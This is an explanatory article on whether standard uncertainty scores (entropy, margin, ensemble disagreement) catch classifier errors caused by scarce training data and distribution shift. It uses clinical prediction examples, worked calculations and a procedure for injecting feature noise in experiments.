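# Whether standard uncertainty scores detect errors caused by scarce training data and distribution shift

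## Scarce data, distribution shift and the uncertainty they cause

Uncertainty quantification is a branch of statistics and machine learning that gives a model's prediction an uncertainty score, which should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. Many common scores, such as entropy, depend only on probabilities that the model itself computes. Those probabilities can be poor when the model has learned from few examples or is applied to data unlike its training data, and both situations are common in practice.

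A diagnostic model trained on the records of fifty patients in one hospital and then used in another will misdiagnose some people. If its uncertainty score is high for those people, a doctor can re-examine them, and the model may be useful despite its mistakes. Mistakes with low scores will go unnoticed. Whether standard scores are high for the patients such a model misdiagnoses is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the score, the model and the cause of the errors.

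Scarce training data and distribution shift both weaken predictions on real hospital data. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compares models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from intensive-care records in Switzerland and the United States. It reports the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random case with sepsis than to a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. A neural network trained on the Swiss records scored 0.665 on patients in Boston. The same kind of network scored 0.750 when trained on all the Boston training records, but only 0.523 when trained on 5% of them. With 10%, it scored 0.686, which was already higher than the score of the Swiss-trained network. Losses on data from other sources are common in radiology too. *Explainability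 and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 algorithms, 81% of which lost accuracy on external data.

### Three distributions and the gaps between them

A classifier is a function that uses a case's features to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes. In the hospital example, the features are the entries in a patient's record (age, sex, test results) and the class is the diagnosis. The classifier learns from the training set, a collection of cases, each with its true class. Its developers check it on a separate collection, the test set.

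*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) distinguishes three probability distributions over features and classes. P_train produced the training set. P_classif is the distribution that the classifier learned. P_test produces the cases on which people use or test the classifier. For a patient with features f, the classifier predicts the class c with the highest probability P_classif(c | f).

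Even in the ideal case, where P_classif equals P_test, the classifier makes mistakes, because two patients with identical features can have different diagnoses, either by chance or because the record omits whatever would tell them apart. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and P_test(c | f) describes it completely. Epistemic uncertainty arises because P_classif and P_test differ. Scarce data and wrong modelling assumptions make P_classif differ from P_train, and distribution shift means that P_train differs from P_test.

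Scarce training data can cause errors that uncertainty scores miss. Suppose that three of the fifty training patients share a certain combination of features, and that 40% of all patients with this combination have the disease. There is a 0.35 probability that at least two of the three have it, in which case a classifier that relies on observed frequencies predicts disease, even though it is the less likely class. There is a 0.06 probability that all three have it. The classifier then estimates a 100% chance of disease, and any score based on that estimate indicates no uncertainty, but the prediction will be wrong for 60% of future patients with this combination. Practical classifiers smooth their estimates, which reduces the effect but does not make up for the missing data.

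In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) simulated samples of 50 to 5,000 participants, with one informative predictor and ten uninformative ones, to examine how much a single person's estimated risk could vary depending only on which participants were sampled. In the smaller samples, the person's estimates often spanned the entire range from 0 to 1.

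Wrong assumptions cause errors at any sample size. The naive Bayes classifier, a simple and popular method, assumes that features are independent within each class. Suppose half of all patients are ill, a positive lab test is four times as common among the ill as among the healthy, and the record contains a second test that always gives the same result as the first. After a positive result, the true odds of disease are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Naive Bayes treats the duplicate as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, giving 16 to 1, or 0.94. Training on a million patients would not correct this error, because the classifier would still treat the two tests as independent.

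In practice nobody knows which assumptions are right, and the choice can greatly change an individual's prediction. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five kinds of model to data from the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using the same six predictors. The models separated patients with a clot from those without about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84. But one patient's estimated risk was 0.03 with a random forest, 0.36 with logistic regression and 0.37 with a neural network.

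Distribution shift adds to this uncertainty. Even a classifier that had learned P_train perfectly would be unreliable if the second hospital's patients followed another distribution. The distance between P_classif and P_test can't be computed from the first hospital's data because, as Detavernier and De Bock point out, measuring it requires labelled cases from P_test. A score that depends on P_classif alone is at best an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and that estimate is sound only to the extent that P_classif is close to P_test.

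### Which gaps more data can close

Adding more patients from the first hospital narrows the gap caused by scarce data, but it does not correct a false independence assumption or remove distribution shift. Correcting the assumption requires a different model, and *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) notes that removing the shift requires labelled data from the place of use. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives a similar list and adds the randomness of training, such as a neural network's random starting weights. Better optimisation or averaging over several runs can reduce this randomness.

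More data from the same source does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, so the definition textbooks often give, uncertainty that more data would remove, is too loose. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small counterexample. Cases come from two regions, and all training cases come from region 0, where the outcome is a fair coin flip. In region 1, a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the outcome. Someone who must predict an outcome in region 1 is completely uncertain, and the uncertainty is epistemic because knowing the bit would remove it. Cases from region 0 carry no information about the bit, however many there are, while a single case from region 1 reveals it. Young therefore separates "sample-reducible" uncertainty, which more of the same data removes, from "mechanism-reducible" uncertainty, which only data from elsewhere can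 remove.

A patient group that the first hospital never admits is a region 1. A group that it rarely admits can be nearly as much of a problem. If the group makes up one in a hundred admissions, a sample of fifty patients includes no one from it about 60% of the time.

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty capture some of its sources better than others. The usual method trains several models and measures how much they disagree. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this leaves out bias, the error that all the models share. They trained such an ensemble on artificial data that included a region where the true curve was hard to learn and the noise was close to zero. The models were systematically wrong there but disagreed little, so the epistemic estimate was low and the aleatoric estimate wrongly counted their error as noise.

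The border between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on which features are measured. As Haußmann and colleagues remark, a die roll is random to anyone who sees only the die, but predictable in principle to someone who tracks its motion in full detail. Similarly, a new blood test can let a model learn to predict what had looked like chance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and finds the distinction, as researchers use it, contradictory. But the distinction is workable once the features are fixed, because aleatoric uncertainty is then the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows P_test(c | f) exactly.

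### Covariate shift and conditional shift

A distribution over features and classes factors as P(f, c) = P(f) · P(c | f). Here P(f) is how common each kind of patient is, and P(c | f) is how likely each condition is for that kind of patient.

Covariate shift changes P(f) but not P(c | f). Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the extreme example of a glucose monitor trained on obese younger men and then used on older men who are not obese. Conditional shift (also called concept shift or concept drift) changes P(c | f), so a patient with the same record now has a different chance of the outcome. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes how this can happen in intensive care. Where staff intervene earlier, fewer patients deteriorate from the same physiological state, so a model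 trained at a hospital where staff intervene later will overestimate their risk.

Covariate shift causes epistemic error only when it moves the classifier to kinds of patients about whom it learned little or learned wrongly. Many shifts are harmless, and Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, criticise monitors that compare only the inputs because they also raise alarms over harmless shifts. Other shifts lower accuracy without adding epistemic error. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs a covariate shift that only brings in more intrinsically ambiguous cases, so the added errors are aleatoric and retraining would not help.

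Conditional shift is harder for uncertainty scores to detect. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper about models that rank shares for investors, proves that if P(c | f) changes while the inputs keep exactly the same distribution, every statistic of the inputs keeps its distribution too. A fixed model's uncertainty score is such a statistic, so its distribution stays the same however many more predictions are wrong, and only observed outcomes can reveal the change. The score may still be useful, because the errors may still fall mostly on the patients with high scores, but it cannot show that errors have become more common.

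The theorem covers the case where the inputs do not change, but they usually do when a model moves between hospitals. Tranchellini and colleagues compared three intensive-care collections and found that between 18 and 29 of 48 clinical variables differed clearly in any pair. An uncertainty score can respond to such differences, but they may not be the part of the change that causes the model's errors.

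According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift is the main kind of shift in images, because people label the same picture consistently, while conditional shift is the main kind in tables, because tables leave out variables that matter. If that is right, an uncertainty score's good results on blurred photographs are weak evidence that it will work on patient records. In their experiments on tabular data, Detavernier and De Bock randomly replace feature values in the training set, which generally causes both kinds of shift at once.

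### What a score is for, and three properties it can have

People use an uncertainty score to decide whether to accept a prediction, reject it and give no answer, defer the case to an expert, or collect more data. The right choice depends on the kind of uncertainty. More training cases help when the uncertainty comes from scarce data, but not when it is aleatoric, in which case another test on the patient may be more useful. In an example from Riley and colleagues, 60% of the plausible values for a patient's risk lie below the threshold for treatment and 40% above it, so doctor and patient may want further information before they act.

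Three properties make a score useful for such decisions, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

An uncertainty score can rise when the model knows less. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) reports this for a model trained on one group of patients and used to make forecasts for another. Its epistemic score was 1.21 to 1.47 times as high on the new group, depending on the quantity forecast, while its aleatoric score hardly changed (0.98 to 1.09 times). This is the desired behaviour, but these ratios compare averages. They could be the same if the score had risen by a similar factor for every patient, whether the forecast was good or bad.

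Another property is ranking, which requires only that wrong predictions get higher scores than right ones. The third is calibration, which means that the model's probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Babic and colleagues imagine a badly calibrated device that reports an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 are ill. If 80 had been ill, the device would have been perfectly calibrated, but its scores would still have been useless for finding its 20 errors because every patient has the same score.

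A confidence score can become better calibrated without getting better at ranking correct predictions above errors, because any strictly increasing transformation of the score preserves the ranking but can improve or worsen calibration. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. They applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With only two classes, this correction cannot change the ranking at all. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes, it improved calibration but made the classifiers hardly any better at abstaining on the right images. Averaging five separately trained networks did improve the ranking.

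A hospital that can recheck one patient in ten mainly needs the scores to rank patients well. One that instead rechecks everyone above a threshold carried over from the first hospital also needs the scores to rise under shift. If they stay low, few patients will cross the threshold, however well the scores rank them. Shift can also make the ranking worse. Rabanser and Papernot tested their classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a hospital not represented in the training data. As the shift grew, accuracy on the predictions left after discarding the most uncertain ones fell further below what a perfect ranking would have achieved.

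## How to compute the standard uncertainty scores

The six standard uncertainty scores are short formulas that take a classifier's estimated class probabilities as input. Three use the probabilities from one model, and three use those from an ensemble, a group of models that all make a prediction for the same case. Detavernier and De Bock compare these scores with their own robustness scores, which measure how far a model's probabilities can change before its prediction does.

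In the table below, p_c is the probability that one model gives to class c, written as P_classif(c | f) in the previous section. The highest probability is p₁ and the next highest is p₂. The entropy of the probabilities, in bits, is H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c. The ensemble has M members, member i gives the probabilities p⁽ⁱ⁾, and p̄ is their average over all members.

| Score | Formula | Models | Intended meaning |
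|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the top probability | 1 − p₁ | 1 | Probability that the prediction is wrong |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | 1 | Lead of the predicted class over its closest rival (a low margin means high uncertainty) |
| Single-model entropy | H(p) | 1 | Aleatoric uncertainty |
| Total entropy | H(p̄) | M | Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together |
| Expected entropy | (1/M) Σ H(p⁽ⁱ⁾) | M | Aleatoric uncertainty |
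| Disagreement score | H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p⁽ⁱ⁾) | M | Epistemic uncertainty |

### Scores from a single model

The single-model scores take almost no extra computation, because the classifier has already computed the probabilities to make its prediction. One minus the top probability is the easiest to interpret, because it would be the exact probability of an error if P_classif were equal to P_test. Entropy measures how close the probabilities are to uniform. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely (1 bit for two classes, 1.58 bits for three).

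With two classes, these three scores always rank predictions identically, by p₁ alone. Since p₂ = 1 − p₁, the margin is 2p₁ − 1, which rises with p₁, while 1 − p₁ falls. The entropy is −p₁ log₂ p₁ − (1 − p₁) log₂(1 − p₁). Its slope, log₂((1 − p₁)/p₁), is negative whenever p₁ is above 0.5, so entropy also falls as p₁ rises. Researchers in active learning, where a model selects the next cases for people to label, know this well. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) notes the equivalence, and *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) implements only one of the three scores because of it. Ten of the fourteen datasets that Detavernier and De Bock use have two classes, so the single-model scores can perform differently only on the other four.

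With three or more classes the rankings can differ. Suppose a classifier gives three patients the following probabilities for three diagnoses.

| Patient | Probabilities | One minus the top probability | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| C | 0.45, 0.43, 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The most uncertain patient depends on the score. Patient A has the smallest margin, B has the highest entropy, and C has the lowest top probability. Entropy is high for B because it includes every class, even those unlikely to be predicted.

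### Scores from an ensemble

Suppose an ensemble has two members, and both give a patient a 50% chance of disease. For another patient, one member gives 90% and the other 10%. The average is 50% for both patients, so the total entropy is 1 bit for each. The expected entropy is 1 bit for the first patient but only 0.47 bits for the second, because each member is fairly confident. The disagreement score is the total entropy minus the expected entropy, which is 0 for the first patient and 0.53 bits for the second.

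This decomposition treats each member as one hypothesis about the true probabilities. If we knew which hypothesis was right, only its entropy would remain. The expected entropy is the average of what would remain, and the disagreement score is the part of the uncertainty that this knowledge would remove. The disagreement score equals the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each member's probabilities and p̄. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give the same probabilities.

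These scores usually take about M times as much computation as a single-model score, because they require training M models and running each one on every new case. The added computation is small for naive Bayes but substantial for a large neural network.

### How to make the members differ

Bootstrap resampling trains each ensemble member on a different version of the training set. Each version contains as many cases as the original, drawn from it at random with replacement. With fifty patients, each version leaves out about 36% of them on average and includes others more than once. The differences between members approximate the differences between models trained on separate samples from the same hospital, which is the variation that scarce data causes. Detavernier and De Bock train ten classifiers this way.

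A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights and usually the order of the training cases, so the networks end up with different weights that fit the data about equally well. The ensemble therefore samples the variation in training. It reflects a lack of data only indirectly, because networks can differ more where few training cases constrain them. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the computation needed for training typically limits deep ensembles to between five and ten networks. An ensemble this small will miss some of the less likely hypotheses, which particularly affects the disagreement score.

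Dropout needs only one network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, to prevent overfitting. If dropout stays on at test time, the same patient gets somewhat different probabilities on each pass through the network, and each pass can serve as a member of an ensemble. This adds computation only at prediction time. But the passes are all variations on one solution, while the networks in a deep ensemble can find quite different solutions. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, call the dropout approach local sampling and the deep ensemble approach global sampling. In their experiments on images, averaging a deep ensemble always improved accuracy over a single network, while averaging dropout passes made little difference.

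The spread of dropout passes is also a doubtful measure of missing data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the spread stays the same however many times every training case is duplicated. Exact duplicates are artificial, but they also trained a small network on growing amounts of data and found that the spread did not converge, while a bootstrap ensemble behaved much more reasonably. This happens because the developer normally fixes the dropout rate in advance. Later methods adjust it to the data.

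None of these methods varies the modelling assumptions or the source of the data. Ten naive Bayes classifiers trained on bootstrap samples would all count the duplicated lab test from the previous section twice and learn from the first hospital's patients, so they may agree on a wrong prediction.

The method of generating members can matter as much as the formula. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then gave them random polygons. They used a deep ensemble and a Laplace approximation, which generates members by random variation around one trained network. Both gave the polygons higher total entropy, as they should. But the total was about five times as high with the Laplace approximation, and almost all of the increase was in the disagreement score. In the deep ensemble, expected entropy rose as well. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not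 Just How Much, But Where*, conclude from tests on medical and other data that the method of generating members affects the scores at least as much as the formula does.

### An illustration: the same entropy from 2 patients and from 98

This example uses invented data to show what the decomposition adds. Let θ be the probability of disease among patients with a certain combination of features. Before seeing any such patients, we treat all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible (a uniform prior). If we observe s ill and t healthy patients, Bayes' rule gives θ a Beta(s + 1, t + 1) distribution, with mean (s + 1)/(s + t + 2). Each value of θ acts as an ensemble member, weighted by its plausibility.

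In one scenario we have seen two patients, both ill, which gives Beta(3, 1). In another we have seen 98 patients, 74 of them ill, which gives Beta(75, 25).

| | 2 patients, both ill | 98 patients, 74 ill |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of disease | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Central 95% of plausible values of θ | 0.29 to 0.99 | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| One minus the top probability | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total entropy (bits) | 0.811 | 0.811 |
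| Expected entropy (bits) | 0.661 | 0.804 |
| Disagreement score (bits) | 0.150 | 0.007 |

The expected entropy has a simple formula when a and b are whole numbers. With S(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, the expected entropy of Beta(a, b) in bits is

[S(a + b) − a/(a + b) · S(a) − b/(a + b) · S(b)] / ln 2.

For Beta(3, 1), the bracket is 25/12 − 11/8 − 1/4 = 11/24, and dividing by ln 2 gives 0.661.

Entropy does not distinguish uncertainty caused by too little data from uncertainty caused by noise. A single model that predicts 0.75 has an entropy of 0.811 bits whether it learned from two patients or from 98, and its top probability and margin are the same too. The two cases call for different responses, because a few more observations could completely change a prediction learned from two patients, but more patients with the same features would hardly change one learned from 98. The disagreement score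 does distinguish the cases, since it is about 21 times as high with two patients as with 98.

### An illustration: how the bootstrap can hide missing data

The disagreement score works only if the ensemble members represent the uncertainty, and bootstrap members can fail to do so when data are scarcest. Suppose we replace the Beta distribution in the same invented example with a bootstrap ensemble. Every sample drawn from two ill patients consists of two ill patients, so all members learn from identical data and make identical predictions, and the disagreement score is zero. If the members use observed frequencies, they all predict disease with probability 1, and the total entropy is also zero.

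With 98 patients, the samples contain different numbers of ill patients. If each member smooths its estimate by adding two imaginary patients, one ill and one healthy, a large bootstrap ensemble has a disagreement score of about 0.007 bits, almost the same as the score from the Beta calculation. So the bootstrap works well when there is plenty of data, but it ranks the prediction based on 98 patients as more uncertain than the one based on two.

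This is common. If 75% of such patients are ill, two chosen at random have the same diagnosis 62.5% of the time. The effect is usually weaker when the two patients belong to a larger training set, because some bootstrap samples include them several times and others not at all. In a set of fifty patients, with the same smoothing, the disagreement score for this combination of features would be about 0.04 bits instead of zero, which is still only about a quarter of the 0.150 bits from the Beta calculation.

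Osband and colleagues show the same problem in regression. They trained small neural networks on eleven points along a line, with the value 5 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else. A bootstrap ensemble had high uncertainty far to the right of the data, because some of the resampled training sets omitted the last point. It had almost none far to the left, because the resampled values there were always 0. An ensemble whose networks differed only in their random starting weights had almost no uncertainty anywhere.

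The Beta calculation avoids this problem because its uniform prior adds uncertainty that the two observations lack. Osband and colleagues give ensembles of neural networks a similar prior by adding a fixed random function, called a prior function, to each member's output and training the member so that the sum fits the data. The members then agree where there are data and tend to differ elsewhere. For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this procedure that also adds noise to the training values is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) tested prior functions on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, and found that they improved joint predictions for several images at once, especially when the training set was small. For predictions on one image at a time, ensembles with and without prior functions performed similarly.

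### Do entropy and mutual information measure the two uncertainties?

Wimmer and colleagues argue that the entropy decomposition is mathematically correct but does not measure what its users want to know. They list properties that measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have when computed from a distribution Q over class probabilities, such as the Beta distribution over θ.

- A0: No measure is negative.
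- A1: Epistemic uncertainty is zero if Q puts all its weight on one value.
- A2: Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when Q is uniform.
- A3: Spreading Q out around the same mean increases epistemic and total uncertainty (a weak version requires only that they do not fall).
- A4: Moving Q towards equal class probabilities, without changing its shape, increases aleatoric and total uncertainty (again with a weak version).
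- A5: Moving Q without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

Total entropy violates the strict version of A3 because it depends only on the mean of Q. It is 1 bit both when Q is uniform from 0 to 1 and when θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The disagreement score distinguishes these cases, but Wimmer and colleagues think it ranks them in the wrong order. It is 0.28 bits for the uniform distribution, which many people use to represent complete ignorance, and 1 bit for the two extreme values, although someone who has ruled out everything in between surely knows more. This ranking violates A2. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the score measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

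The disagreement score also violates A5. It is 0.039 bits if θ is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, 0.043 bits between 0.45 and 0.85, and 0.068 bits between 0.6 and 1, although θ is known equally precisely in all three cases. Wimmer and colleagues miscalculate the second value as 0.08, but the correct value also violates A5.

Wimmer and colleagues criticize expected entropy because it averages over the model's current distribution over parameters, which makes it unreliable when that distribution is based on little data. It can be higher or lower than the true aleatoric uncertainty. In the Beta illustration, if the true value of θ is 0.75, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.811 bits. The expected entropy is 0.72 bits before any data, 0.661 after two patients and 0.804 after 98. They also question whether the two uncertainties should add up to the total. At the start of learning, ideal measures of epistemic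 and total uncertainty would both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting one from the other gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when the outcomes are noisy.

### Replies and other measures

Wimmer and colleagues' objection that the disagreement score violates A3 is mistaken. Their example moves the mean of Q from 0.70 to 0.50, so it does not test the axiom. If Q spreads out while its mean stays the same, total entropy does not change and expected entropy falls because entropy is concave, so the disagreement score must rise. In a later paper from the same group, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) prove that entropy-based measures calculated class by class satisfy the strict version of A3. With two classes, these measures are twice the ordinary entropy-based measures.

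A2 is open to dispute, as Sale and colleagues acknowledge. Young's example of the hidden bit, from the previous section, is the case in which θ is either 0 or 1. All the uncertainty is epistemic, so a disagreement score of 1 bit seems right. With a uniform Q, knowing θ would usually still leave the outcome uncertain. The disagreement score measures how much knowing θ would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Measuring how little is known about θ itself requires a different score.

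Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, give a more general reply by deriving the measures from a loss function, which penalizes a predicted probability according to the outcome. Logarithmic loss leads to expected entropy and the disagreement score, and squared loss leads to measures based on variance. In their view, the axioms are requirements on the loss. A5, for example, requires a change in probability of a given size to count equally everywhere between 0 and 1. Under logarithmic loss, changes near 0 and 1 count for more, in line with the log-odds, which change by 0.41 between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 but by 2.50 between 0.89 and 0.99. This explains why the measures differ, but a hospital must still choose a loss, and its choice should depend on how much harm its errors cause.

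Alamri and colleagues also point out that the meaning of this disagreement depends on how the ensemble is used. If a hospital will use one member chosen at random, the disagreement is uncertainty about which model it will get. If it will use the average of all members, the ensemble is a single model, and the disagreement becomes part of that model's entropy. Their decomposition has another term for bias, the distance between the average prediction and the truth. They do not count bias as uncertainty, while Jiménez and colleagues count it as part of epistemic uncertainty, but both groups agree that the usual scores leave it out.

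Sale and colleagues propose variance as an alternative. For each class, the variance of the outcome is the sum of the average of θ(1 − θ), which they interpret as aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of θ, which they interpret as epistemic uncertainty. Adding up each quantity over the classes gives measures that satisfy all the axioms except A2, which holds only for total uncertainty. In the Beta illustration, the epistemic part is about 20 times larger after two patients (0.075) than after 98 (0.0037), so it separates the two scenarios about as well as the disagreement score does.

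Variance can understate disagreement about rare classes. If the average probability of a class is 0.01, its variance cannot exceed 0.0099, however much the members disagree. Toure and Stephens correct for this by dividing the variance for each class by twice its average probability. The results add up to approximately the disagreement score, in natural units, and show which classes the members disagree about. The correction violates A5, but they accept this because it makes rare and common classes comparable. On photographs of diabetic eye disease, they used the values for the severe grades to decide which predictions to reject. Their measure of severe cases missed among the accepted predictions was 34.7% lower than with the ordinary disagreement score. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since the ordinary score is not designed to detect severe cases.

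Other proposals compare the members with each other instead of with their average, or reverse the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Alamri and colleagues show that several of these measures become infinite if one member gives zero probability to a class and another does not, while the ordinary disagreement score is always finite. A more radical option replaces Q with an unweighted set of probability distributions, which can distinguish complete ignorance from the knowledge that all outcomes are equally likely. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) proposes a measure of epistemic uncertainty for such sets and proves that it satisfies the first four of six axioms from the field of imprecise probability.

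The choice among these measures has made little difference to finding errors on standard image datasets. Sale and colleagues found that variance and entropy gave nearly the same accuracy after rejecting the most uncertain predictions on CIFAR-10. Schweighofer and colleagues averaged results over four datasets while rejecting up to half of the predictions. When a deep ensemble of ten networks made the predictions, mean accuracy was 90.2% with total entropy and 90.1% with either expected entropy or the disagreement score, compared with 83.0% with random rejection. When one network made the predictions, mean accuracy was 87.5% with its own entropy and 88.1% with either the ensemble's total entropy or its disagreement score. Epistemic uncertainty was probably low because the training sets were large and the test images came from the same sources, which left little room for the scores to differ.

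## How to create data scarcity and feature noise for a test

Researchers can compare uncertainty scores under high epistemic uncertainty by finding a natural example, such as a model moved to a new hospital, or by creating the uncertainty themselves. Two simple ways to create it are to train on few cases and to corrupt the feature values in the training set. Researchers can choose the amount of each, which is rarely possible with natural examples.

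### The procedure

Detavernier and De Bock vary the number of training cases, N, and the feature noise, β. They use the following procedure for each pair of values.

1. Set aside a test set and leave its values unchanged.
2. Draw N training cases at random from the remaining cases.
3. Go through every feature value in the training set and, with probability β, replace it with one of that feature's other values, picked uniformly at random. Leave the classes unchanged.
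4. Train the classifier on the corrupted set. For the ensemble scores, also train one member on each of several bootstrap samples of that set.
5. Predict the class of every test case, compute the uncertainty scores, and record whether the prediction is right.
6. Repeat all the steps with new random draws.

Detavernier and De Bock used N = 50, 100 and 200 and β = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, with seven random draws for each of the nine combinations. (Their paper calls β "label noise" in places, although it alters only the features.) They needed a single classifier and ten ensemble members for each of the 63 training sets, or 693 classifiers in total. Training that many takes moments with naive Bayes but much longer with large neural networks.

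Any tuning and the training of the ensemble should use only the corrupted data, because the developer of a real classifier would have no other data. If each bootstrap sample received fresh noise, the ensemble's members would differ more than those of a real developer's ensemble could, and the disagreement score would look better than it is.

Training sets of different sizes N can be drawn independently, or they can be nested, so that the set of 200 contains the set of 100, which contains the set of 50. Nesting makes the effect of N easier to see, because luck in the choice of cases affects the sizes in similar ways. The noise can be nested too. The experimenter can assign each feature value one random number between 0 and 1 and corrupt the values whose number is below β, so that every value corrupted at β = 0.1 is also corrupted at β = 0.2.

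Neural networks trained on less data need more passes through it, because they would otherwise take fewer training steps and fit even the small set poorly. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trained networks on seven shares of the data, from 1% to 100%, and made the number of passes inversely proportional to the amount of data. They also sampled within each class to keep the class proportions fixed. This reduces random variation, but it also removes one effect of scarcity, which is that class proportions in small datasets vary by chance. If 20% of patients have a disease, a random sample of fifty patients contains between 5 and 15 with the disease about 95% of the time.

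The replacement rule works only for features with a finite list of values, and Detavernier and De Bock removed continuous features from their datasets. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) instead add Gaussian noise to numerical features. They set the noise level by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, so the noise variance is 10^(−SNR/10) times the feature's variance. At 0 decibels the two variances are equal, and at 10 decibels the noise has a tenth of the feature's variance.

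Noise has to cause additional errors before a test can show whether a score flags them, so its effect on accuracy is worth checking. Khomiakov and Frellsen gave the language model GPT-5-mini 20 examples from each of 138 tabular classification tasks and asked it to classify further cases with increasing amounts of noise. Its accuracy fell significantly on only 49 tasks. Even without noise, it tended to be less accurate on the other 89 tasks, so it may have made little use of their features.

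### What feature noise does to a learned probability

Take one value of a feature with k possible values, and let p be its true probability among cases of a certain class. After corruption, a training case can have this value for two reasons. Either it had the value originally and kept it, which has probability (1 − β)p, or it had another value (probability 1 − p), the noise replaced that value (probability β), and the replacement was this value out of the k − 1 options. The probability in the corrupted data is therefore

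(1 − β)p + β(1 − p)/(k − 1).

With enough data, the classifier learns this probability instead of p. Rearranging the formula shows that the noise multiplies the distance between p and 1/k by 1 − βk/(k − 1), which flattens the distribution towards uniform. At β = 0.2, the factor is 0.60 for a feature with two values, 0.70 for three and 0.78 for ten. The same β therefore degrades binary features the most, and at β = 0.5 they carry no information.

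Flattening weakens strong evidence far more than weak evidence. Suppose a binary feature is positive in 99% of class A cases and 1% of class B cases, so a positive value favours A by 99 to 1. At β = 0.2, the probabilities become 0.794 and 0.206, and the ratio drops to 3.9 to 1. For a feature with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio starts at 4 to 1 and drops only to 2.1 to 1.

β applies to single values, so its effect on whole records depends on the number of features. The datasets that Detavernier and De Bock use have between 7 and 29 features. At β = 0.2, about 21% of records with 7 features remain intact, compared with one in 650 of those with 29.

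The effect of feature noise also depends on whether the features change independently. Petety, Tripathi and Hemachandra (2019), in *Attribute noise robust binary classification*, contrast sensors that have their own batteries and fail one at a time with sensors that share a power supply and fail together. They code binary features and classes as −1 and 1 and fit a linear model without an intercept by least squares. If all the features of a case flip together with probability p, every weight shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2p, which is the flattening factor for two values. The predictions stay the same for any p below 0.5. If the features flip independently, the weights can change relative to one another, which can change the predictions. An experimenter who corrupts whole records may therefore find much less harm than one who corrupts single values at the same rate.

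### Why the test needs a grid and many draws

Reducing N at β = 0 shows the effect of scarcity alone, and raising β at a very large N shows the effect of noise alone. When N is small and β is above zero, the two effects are not additive, because flattening brings the classes closer together and the classifier then needs more cases to distinguish them. For a weak binary feature, β = 0.2 reduces the difference between the classes to 60% of its original size. Detecting that difference takes about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many cases, so 100 noisy cases are about as useful for this purpose as 36 clean ones.

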